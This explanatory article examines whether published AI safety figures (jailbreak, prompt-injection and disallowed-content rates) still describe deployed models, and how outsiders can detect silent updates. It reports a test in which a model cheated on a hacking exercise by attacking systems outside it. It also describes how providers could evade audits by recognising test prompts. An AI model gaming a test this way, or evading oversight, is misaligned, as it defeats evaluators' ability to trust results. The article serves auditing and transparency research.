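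Some tables in a system card can cover the model alone, while others cover the model with added protections. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with the extra protections for that age group switched on, but ran its main tests for disallowed content on the model alone. Test settings also vary. The August card for GPT-5.6 gives safety results at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the model that way. Paying users could choose a higher effort, so those results may not describe the responses they received.

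The Astra system card reports one test both with and without OpenAI's confirmation policy, the instructions on when a model must ask the user before acting. Models did office work with email, browsers and sales software, and OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it. If OpenAI rewrote the policy, only the rates measured with it would go out of date.

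*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis published by FAR.AI, argues that companies should always report results both from tests with safeguards, which show how well the safeguards work, and from tests without them, which show what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. A model may seem safe only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, in which case its safeguards may be too weak for a more capable successor.

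The analysis illustrates this with four older models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
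|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if we consider only their knowledge. Considering only compliance makes o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had far less knowledge.

The same argument applies to patches. Suppose that attacks on a model alone succeed 20% of the time, and that its classifiers block nine out of ten of the harmful answers. The attack success rate in service is 2%. The developer later releases a snapshot on which attacks succeed 40% of the time, but improves the classifiers to block 19 out of 20 harmful answers, so the rate in service is still 2%. If the developer published only that rate, it would report no change, even though anyone who got around the classifiers would now succeed twice as often.

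OpenAI's jailbreak figures come from tests of a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse harmful requests but that has no classifiers around it. The figures don't quite fit either of the analysis's categories, because they measure neither what the model could do without any safeguards nor how well the whole system resists attacks.

### New values for old models

A new card usually compares the new model with its predecessors, so it may contain new figures for a model that people already use. OpenAI warns that these can differ from the figures it published at launch, but its wording varies. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 attributes the comparison values to "recent snapshots" of the older models in one place and to their "latest versions" in another. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes in one place that the values may reflect later versions and in another that they come from the latest ones.

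If an old model's score differs between two system cards, OpenAI may have updated the model or changed the test, or the difference may be chance. OpenAI says its policies, judges and test sets change over time, and advises against comparing new results with scores from earlier cards.

Some comparison values are reused from earlier tests. Both the July card and the Astra card include results for HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions from clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5 in both, with an average answer of 3,228 characters. The scores and average lengths for GPT-5.5 and the other two GPT-5.6 models are also identical in the two cards. A new run would almost certainly have produced answers of slightly different length, so OpenAI must have reused the July results. On this test, at least, the Astra card compares Astra with the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, not the updated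 version that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August, which scored 54.0.

The August card is more helpful because it lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in separate columns. The table below gives the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, standard test | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
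| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |

The first three columns show how much a model's scores can change while its name stays the same. The May update raised the score for gore by 19 points and the score for sexual content involving minors by 16. The June update greatly improved the score for self-harm, while the score for sexual content involving minors fell by 5 points. OpenAI doesn't say whether that fall could be due to chance.

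OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to the June update in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. By "comparable" it means it found no statistically significant difference. Extremism counted as comparable even though its score fell from 94.3% to 90.6%, which means the share of unsafe responses rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. The test evidently can't reliably detect changes of that size.

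Even this card does not include every version in every table. Its prompt injection table stops at the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant and omits the June update, which GPT-5.6 replaced.

Sometimes OpenAI retires a test. The July card has two sets of prompt injections, one hidden in connected apps and one aimed at search and other tools. OpenAI left both out of the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. That is clearly true of the first set, where GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of attacks. But it resisted only 91.0% on the second, and the Astra card doesn't show how Astra would have done on that set.

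Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and used automated labels to estimate how often Sol would break OpenAI's rules. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it could not fairly check them against what happened after that model's release because it had changed the forecasting method in the meantime.

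### The two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

The safety tables in the August card don't compare the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the July version of the same name, which Codex and ChatGPT Work were still using. The new version replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, so OpenAI compared it with that model. Readers can't compare the two versions using the July card's results either, because those come from different settings.

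This also affected later comparisons. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different. For someone who had used Sol only in those conversations, the announcement described Astra's improvements over a version they had not used.

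The most worrying result in the August card is a fall in the share of safe replies about self-harm, from 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had another model play a user in long conversations designed to draw out unsafe answers, and checked every reply. The share of unsafe replies tripled, a change OpenAI reports was statistically significant. The two models scored almost the same on the standard self-harm test, so the weakness seems to appear mainly in long or hostile conversations.

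OpenAI also tested the new model with real users before the launch and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

Both results could be right. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI built the test around cases that earlier models had handled badly. Real users rarely behave this way, and safeguards left out of the offline test also protect them. But an online experiment can easily miss a change in something rare. Suppose unsafe answers rose from 2 to 3 in every 10,000. With 100,000 answers from each model, there would be about 20 unsafe answers from the old one and 30 from the new one, a difference that could well be chance. With a million answers from each, the increase would be obvious. OpenAI published neither the size of its experiment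 nor the rates, so readers can't tell how reassuring its result is.

OpenAI used the most recent version as the baseline, which showed what changed for people in ChatGPT that day. Sol would have looked better against the May update, because its 90.1% in the long conversations would have been an improvement on that update's 85.2%.

### The GPT-5 addendum

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to improve its answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later on 27 October, gives results for both the old and new versions. Until then, users could not look up results for the new version.

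The addendum compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Test | Safe responses, 15 August | Safe responses, 3 October | Change in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% | −95% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | −44% |
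| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | +12% |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% | −42% |
| Jailbreaks, violence | 94.2% | 96.8% | −45% |

OpenAI's headline claim is that the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. None of these rows shows a reduction in that range. The claim uses a different standard, since a response can fall short of what OpenAI wants without breaking its rules. But readers can't reproduce the 65–80% figure from the addendum.

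The largest improvements also come from the least reliable comparison. OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for this update and ran them on the August version afterwards. It built the tests around cases its existing models had not handled well, so the August version's poor score partly reflects how OpenAI chose the cases. The improvement from 27.3% to 92.6% is too large to dismiss, but it would probably have been smaller on a fresh sample of difficult conversations.

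The jailbreak results are more surprising, because OpenAI had not presented the update as a patch against jailbreaks. The company tested both versions with known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. The updated model gave fewer unsafe responses in all four categories of harm, by between a third and almost half. If these differences are real, an update made for another purpose put the August attack success rates out of date, and someone looking only for announced jailbreak fixes would have missed the change. The addendum gives no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller changes in the table, including the slight decline on extremism, may be due to chance.

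### Changes to the Astra card

OpenAI sometimes edits a system card after publishing it. On 3 August 2026, 25 days after the GPT-5.6 card first appeared, OpenAI added results from tests against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and dated the new passage. The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards both open with a change log. The Astra log lists six changes in September 2026, made for quite different purposes.

| Date | Change | Purpose |
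|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Clarified how the alignment tests relate to Astra's training, and expanded on their limits | Explanation |
| 9 September | Renamed and rewrote a section on models that reason about how testers will grade them, and removed a chart comparing results | Explanation |
| 22 September | Revised Astra's HealthBench scores because OpenAI had configured the test wrongly | Correction |
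| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | New models |
| 22 September | Noted changes to some alignment tests, and gave Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix | New measurement |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on dots, a kind of always-on agent that runs on Astra | New product |

The HealthBench entry corrects scores that were wrong from the start, so anyone who quoted them should replace them. The log omits the old scores, but OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 64.7 in the corrected card. The error therefore probably lowered Astra's score by about 1.3 points.

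The new alignment results are different. The old ones still describe how Astra did on the old tests, so a reader now has two valid sets of results for the same model. The new set does not mean that OpenAI got the first one wrong or that Astra has changed.

Some discrepancies have no explanation in the log. In one test, a model works on an extremely hard hacking exercise and can cheat by attacking a system outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48.2% of the time according to the launch announcement and 55.4% according to the card. Differences in reasoning effort alone can't explain the gap, because the card's figure is for the highest effort and the announcement describes its scores as the maximum at any effort. OpenAI may have counted attacks differently in the two documents.

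The log's six entries record changes to the document, and none mentions a change to Astra or its safeguards. On launch day, however, OpenAI said that it planned to introduce less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards in the coming weeks through a programme called Daybreak, and that it was working to reduce unnecessary interruptions by its monitoring system. Someone who read the log as a history of the deployed system could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed in September.

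### Updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna

Documents can accumulate quickly, as they did for the smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. OpenAI published its first safety results for them on 22 September, in the appendix to the Astra card. At that point the models were available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, but not yet in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

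Fifteen days later, on 7 October, OpenAI published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). It covers much of what a full card would, with sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks over several turns, prompt injection, mental health and alignment. On the same day, OpenAI moved its Chat Latest alias to a new snapshot. This looks like a repeat of August, when OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT conversations their own version of a model already in use elsewhere, though the matching dates don't prove it.

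An addendum for another update to Luna followed, dated 29 October, making three safety documents on Luna in 37 days. The two from October have their own entries in OpenAI's list of publications, *Deployment safety*, but the September appendix is part of the Astra card. Someone who found only that appendix could easily mistake its figures for current ones.

The addenda's titles don't follow one system either. The addendum to Luna's card covers an update to Luna, but an addendum to Astra's card in the same list covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model with a different name. Readers have to open an addendum to find out whether it replaces the figures they already have or describes something else.

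### The o1 card and its checkpoints

Even on the day it is published, a system card can describe a different version from the one in service. OpenAI's December 2024 card for its reasoning model o1 reported tests of several checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on some of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model.

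In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi called it unacceptable that the card included results from a version of o1 other than the one released, because the tests were supposed to establish whether o1 was safe to release. If the released model was more capable than the one tested, the results could have understated its dangers. He asked OpenAI which results described the final model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

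The evidence thezvi quotes does not fully support his title. Roon's replies concerned tests of dangerous capabilities and an engineering benchmark. thezvi assumed that the jailbreak results also came from an earlier checkpoint, which would explain why o1 did worse than the preview version on StrongREJECT, but nobody at OpenAI had confirmed this assumption. His broader complaint still holds, because readers of the card could not easily tell which version produced which result.

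Outside testers often have to work with early versions because they need time with a model before its release. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, using what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version. OpenAI states this in the card, so readers know that Apollo's results are for a different version, but they have to trust OpenAI that the difference was small.

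### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic promises to keep a snapshot's weights fixed, so if a later card reports a different result for the same snapshot, changed weights can't be the reason. With OpenAI's comparison values, readers often can't rule out that the model itself has changed.

Parts of a system card can go out of date even when the model's weights don't change. Anthropic changed the classifiers used with Fable 5 at least twice in the summer of 2026 and announced those changes in separate posts, so someone who read only the model's original card would not have learned of them.

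Anthropic also reports some figures as the maximum over several snapshots. This is a cautious way to judge how dangerous a model might be, but the maximum may come from a snapshot that the company didn't release. It is also likely to be too high, because it favours snapshots that scored high by chance. If three snapshots each had a true attack success rate of 10% and testers attacked each one 200 times, the highest of the three measured rates would be nearly 12% on average. A later test of the released snapshot alone would probably give a lower rate even if nobody had patched it.

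*Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that Anthropic tested Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities on "low-refusal" versions and did not publish results with safeguards, while Google's card for Gemini 1.5 included only results with safeguards. A later patch could make Google's figures out of date but not Anthropic's, which described versions that the public never used. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. These findings concern old models, and Anthropic has since published prompt injection results both with and without safeguards.

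Google and xAI have also revised model cards after publishing them. A revision can make a card describe the current system more accurately, but it can also remove the evidence of what changed. Unless the company keeps the old figures and explains each new one, a reader of the latest copy can't tell whether a figure changed because the company corrected a mistake, ran a new test or updated the model.

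## Can an outsider tell whether the tested version is the one in service?

Suppose a system card gives a model's attack success rate as 6%, and a researcher starts using that model a few months later. Before applying the figure, the researcher needs to know whether the answers come from the version the company tested. Confirming this requires a chain of custody, a publicly checkable link from a published test result to the version now in service. Two audits in 2026 looked for such links in companies' public documents, and neither found a complete one.

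Outsiders can still watch for changes by comparing a model's answers over time. This can cost very little, but it is better at detecting a change than at confirming that nothing important has changed.

### What companies publish

The Silent Updates Scorecard by Abraham and Bucknall has 29 questions about versions, changelogs, safety evaluations and related practices. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also rated seven hosts (companies that run models from several developers) on four separate questions. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. This is a weaker safeguard than having a second person score independently.

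| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of different versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents how customers can fix the version they use | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
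| Lets outsiders match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The zeros are the most reliable counts, because the researchers searched archived pages, technical documentation and system card appendices for counterexamples before accepting them. The number of companies that document behaviour changes in existing versions is unclear, because the paper gives it as four in words but as three in the score printed beside it. Many of the documents date from May 2026 or earlier, and companies have published new ones since.

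OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match them to any dated snapshot. API customers can choose a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but they cannot tell from the card whether its safety results apply to that snapshot.

Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability results are maximums over several internal snapshots. Even for the other results, customers have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the same weights with the same classifiers and system prompt.

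The total scores are a poor guide to whether anyone can check a safety figure. OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points, despite the gap in the GPT-5 card, because companies also earned points for practices such as giving long notice before retiring a model. The average was 16.4, and Meta scored lowest with 8. A company with a low score may still keep complete internal records that it doesn't publish, so the score is not evidence of misconduct.

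People who use only a chatbot have even less information. Seven of the nine companies run one, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses.

Hosts add further uncertainty. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which also runs the model, does not. Lower precision can change a model's answers, so a safety result from one host may not hold on the other. Hosts can also keep a model in service after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

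The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, covered 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). Its standard was similar but also required a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits earlier safety claims. No provider met the full standard. The audits agree on the main point, but both relied on public documents, so neither shows whether the companies themselves could trace a result to a served version.

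### Claims that stay attached to a version

Ristea and Mavroudis give a more precise description of what is missing. They call a safety claim "bound" if a model's name leads to the same configuration in every situation where people will rely on the claim:

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

Here i is the name, c is one use of it, C is the set of uses the claim should cover, and r(i; c) is the configuration the name leads to in use c. This must be the same configuration, s, for every c in C.

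The larger C is, the harder a claim is to bind. A claim about one business account on one afternoon is easy to bind, but a regulator's finding usually has to cover the general public for months, across different countries and types of account. If the configuration changes within that period, the claim becomes unbound, even if it is still true.

OpenAI used to give outsiders some help in checking whether the tested version was the one in service, through system_fingerprint, a code attached to each response that Ristea and Mavroudis collected in the spring of 2026. If a model name always led to the same configuration, all 11,600 responses collected under that name should have carried the same code.

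| Model name | Type | Share of responses with the most common code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

The 223 codes may not represent 223 versions of GPT-4.1, since a new code may reflect only different hardware or serving software. The researchers call a model name unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, but they counted codes without comparing the answers. Their results still show that a customer can't use the code to confirm that a request has reached the tested configuration.

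A sudden change in the whole set of codes might still reveal that an alias has moved to a different snapshot. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI says it pointed to, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. But OpenAI now lists the field containing the codes as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

### Comparing a model's answers

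An auditor who cannot rely on the provider's labels can compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to a reference system and to the service under test. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they contain the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is:

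distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose answers within each set match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 18. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If shuffling rarely produces a distance as large as 4, the two systems probably differ.

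Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then audited nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host), 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

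Detecting a difference does not show whether the service has become better or worse. When Gao and colleagues compared hosts on programming tasks, the distance between two hosts' answers was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. There is no reason to expect that distance to measure safety more precisely.

The larger problem is getting a reference copy to compare with the service. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Meta's published weights, but outsiders don't have the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services* that, for closed models, an auditor can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. A researcher who started collecting answers in March could learn that the service had changed by June. But the comparison would not show that the March version was the one tested for the system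 card, unless the developer had also published answers from the tested version.

#### Cheaper ways to detect a change

Monitoring a service continuously requires a cheaper test. Some APIs return the model's probabilities for possible tokens, and a slight change in the weights can shift these probabilities even when the text stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that they could track a model by requesting a single token at a time. They estimated the yearly cost at $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

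The researchers used the method to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. The researchers also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. An outsider who correctly detects a change may therefore still get no explanation for it.

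*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 API providers, four of which, including Anthropic, returned no token probabilities in March 2025.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) designed a test for detecting changes to a model that needs only the first token of each answer. They looked for short prompts on which a model was almost evenly split between two first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes it give the same one every time.

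The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and then asked each prompt three times a day. A single prompt is not enough because an unchanged model that chooses each of two tokens half the time would still give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts on the same day is about 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. The researchers also ignored changes that lasted less than four days.

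Over 23 days, the test found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, recording that the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a larger model. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, or about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices.

The test needs a suitable prompt, and a wider search found none for about 22% of 131 endpoints. The test also fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token the model writes. Only two of the 131 endpoints had this problem, but the search excluded more expensive endpoints, so these figures are weak evidence about flagship models.

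### Why a safety patch can escape detection

These tests respond to changes of any kind, but a safety patch may be one of the harder kinds to detect, depending largely on which layer the developer patches. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time on unrelated extracts from Wikipedia. A patch that retrains the model may therefore be detectable in ordinary answers.

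A patch to a classifier may leave no trace that an outsider can detect. If it only blocks more requests about biological weapons, tests that compare answers about Wikipedia, or the first token after a short random prompt, will show no change. A developer could replace the classifier several times without these tests detecting it. Retraining a classifier is also one of the quickest ways to respond to a new jailbreak.

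The arithmetic of random testing is discouraging. Suppose a patch changes the response to 1 prompt in 1,000. The chance that 500 random prompts will all miss the change is:

(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.61, or 61%

The auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. The auditor would then have to distinguish the changed response from the ordinary variation between attempts.

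A patch could realistically change as few as 1 in 1,000 answers. OpenAI predicted that 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in ChatGPT would contain disallowed sexual content, so a perfect patch for that problem would change about 1 answer in 1,400.

Choosing relevant prompts works much better. If the same patch changes the response to one in five known jailbreaks, a test using 20 independently chosen jailbreaks would miss it only about 1% of the time. But the auditor has to guess which kind of harm the developer has patched, and sending many harmful requests can get an account suspended. Targeted tests are also likely to miss a change that nobody thought to look for.

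Passing a test is weaker evidence that the model is the same than failing is that it differs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to audit unofficial resellers of well-known models, with prompts that included two sets of harmful requests. It found differences at some resellers, but warns that a pass would apply only to the samples tested and would not certify that a reseller was serving the right model.

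Small changes to the weights can also go undetected. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version of it, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. On smaller models, model equality testing detected compression in fewer than 20% of trials, far below the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported for a wider mix of changes. An auditor therefore can't assume that the published detection rate will hold for another model or kind of change.

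Asking the model which version it is doesn't help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could often name their developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about details such as their size or compression. A model's explanation of its own refusals can be equally hard to verify. In *the name is not the model*, the model cited an unlogged rule, which it may have invented or which a hidden part of the service may have supplied.

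#### Providers that recognise the test

The examples so far assume that the provider isn't trying to hide a change. A provider that wanted to hide one could recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the old version, and all other prompts to the new one. It could also adjust the new version to give the old answers to the test prompts.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which lets other researchers repeat the test, and a private set that the auditor changes regularly. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while those to the private prompts change, the provider may have adapted to the test. The auditor would need to make the private prompts look like ordinary traffic, for example by spreading them across accounts and locations. These measures make deception harder, but they can't prove that a determined provider is still serving the tested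 version.

#### Permission to test

Abraham and Bucknall counted six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. A university group that measures refusal rates may never face a complaint under such a clause, but it can't be sure of that.

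In July 2025, Anthropic enforced such a clause against a competitor by cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. This is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat independent researchers, who don't sell a rival model. Companies can also publish a great deal about their models while limiting outside checks. Cohere, for example, has the most explicit ban, but it earned 62.9% of the points available to it on the scorecard, the largest share of any company.

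### Evidence that only the provider can supply

An outsider could learn much more if the provider attached evidence of the version to the service itself. The simplest form is a content hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes even slightly. Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps older versions available. An evaluator can record the hash next to an attack success rate and later request the same version.

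This was the strongest link Abraham and Bucknall found, and hashes take almost no computation. But a hash covers only the files that go into it, so a filter elsewhere in the service could change without changing the hash. The customer also has to trust the host to run the version whose hash it displays.

Hardware attestation reduces how much an outsider has to trust the provider. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator should not be able to alter unnoticed. When the model starts, the hardware produces a signed report that identifies the model's weights and settings. The protected area then signs each answer with a key tied to that report. An outsider can check the signature and compare the report with the one for the tested version without seeing the weights.

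Running a model with hardware attestation on NVIDIA's Hopper chips slows most queries by less than 7%, according to Zhou and colleagues, and the slowdown is close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Apple already uses hardware attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing AI requests from its devices. Setting up attestation for a large commercial model would be harder. Ristea and Mavroudis say it would take considerable engineering work and a system for managing keys that does not yet exist for AI services.

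Attestation fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system and falsifies the reports. Researchers have also found ways to attack the protected areas of chips it relies on. A safety classifier that runs on a separate server would need its own attestation, or the provider could change it without changing the report on the model.

Frequent harmless changes would also make attestation harder to use in practice. If a service moves between dozens of configurations, as OpenAI's codes suggest, an outsider would see dozens of different attestation reports. The developer would have to say which configurations it considers equivalent to the tested version, and outsiders would need a reason to accept that judgement. Attestation would show exactly when the configuration had changed, but outsiders would still need a new test to find out whether the attack success rate had changed too.

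Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular model produced an answer, while keeping the model's weights secret. The method is still too slow for a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that works for models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and takes up to 15 minutes per proof.

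Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that all the cryptographic and hardware methods needed the provider's cooperation. Model equality testing was the only method in their review that let customers check for themselves which model they were getting. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend attestation for regulation, where companies have a reason to cooperate, and repeated comparison of outputs for researchers who mainly need a warning that a system may have changed.

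## How should researchers, businesses and users read the figures?

Readers usually can't tell how far a launch figure is from the current rate, but they can often work out whether it is likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A patch tends to make it too pessimistic. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of a set of jailbreaks about non-violent crime, compared with 4.3% for the October version, so anyone who still quoted the August result after the update was overstating the risk.

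New attacks make a published safety figure too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's original computer-use test, but a stronger attacker later reached a 78.6% success rate within 200 attempts.

An update that loosens a model's refusals has the same effect. GPT-5.5 Instant produced disallowed sexual content involving minors in 0.9% of test cases after its May 2026 update and in 6.1% after its June update. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise. A reader who relied on the May result in July would have overestimated the model's safety.

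The figure may also come from a different product setting from the one the reader uses. If a business read Grok 4.1 Fast's result with reasoning on but turned reasoning off for faster answers, it would have far less protection than it expected against attacks spread over several exchanges.

A figure can be wrong in different directions for different attackers. By November 2023, the March figure for GPT-3.5 was far too high for someone copying old jailbreaks and too low for someone writing new ones.

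### What a failed replication shows

Suppose a paper reports a jailbreak that worked on a commercial model, but it fails when another team tries it six months later. The original result may have been wrong, the second team may have made a mistake, or the provider may have changed the system.

If the model had stayed fixed, the failure would count heavily against the paper. Say that the second team is 80% confident in the original result before it starts. A test on an unchanged model would reproduce a sound result 90% of the time and appear to reproduce an unsound one 10% of the time. After a failure, the team's confidence should fall to:

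0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the provider has completely blocked the attack since the paper appeared. A blocked attack fails whether or not the original result was sound. The chance of failure is therefore 55% for a sound result and 95% for an unsound one, and the team's confidence should fall only to:

0.8 × 0.55 ÷ (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 70%

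The failure is still evidence that the attack, run in this way, does not work on the current service, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack did not work six months earlier.

Reporting a flaw can make the result harder to reproduce, because the developer may fix it. After Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon researchers' technique, a team that tried it on Fable 5 in July would almost certainly have failed, even though the original finding was correct. Developers also have the most reason to fix the worst flaws, so the most important attack papers may be the hardest to reproduce.

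Before reporting a flaw, researchers can finish collecting their evidence and ask an independent team to repeat the attack in confidence while it still works. Never reporting the flaw would keep the result reproducible but leave users exposed. If researchers test again after the report, they should present the two results as measurements of the system on different dates.

### The case for open-weight models

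*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers use open-weight models whenever they can. It argues that closed services create three problems.

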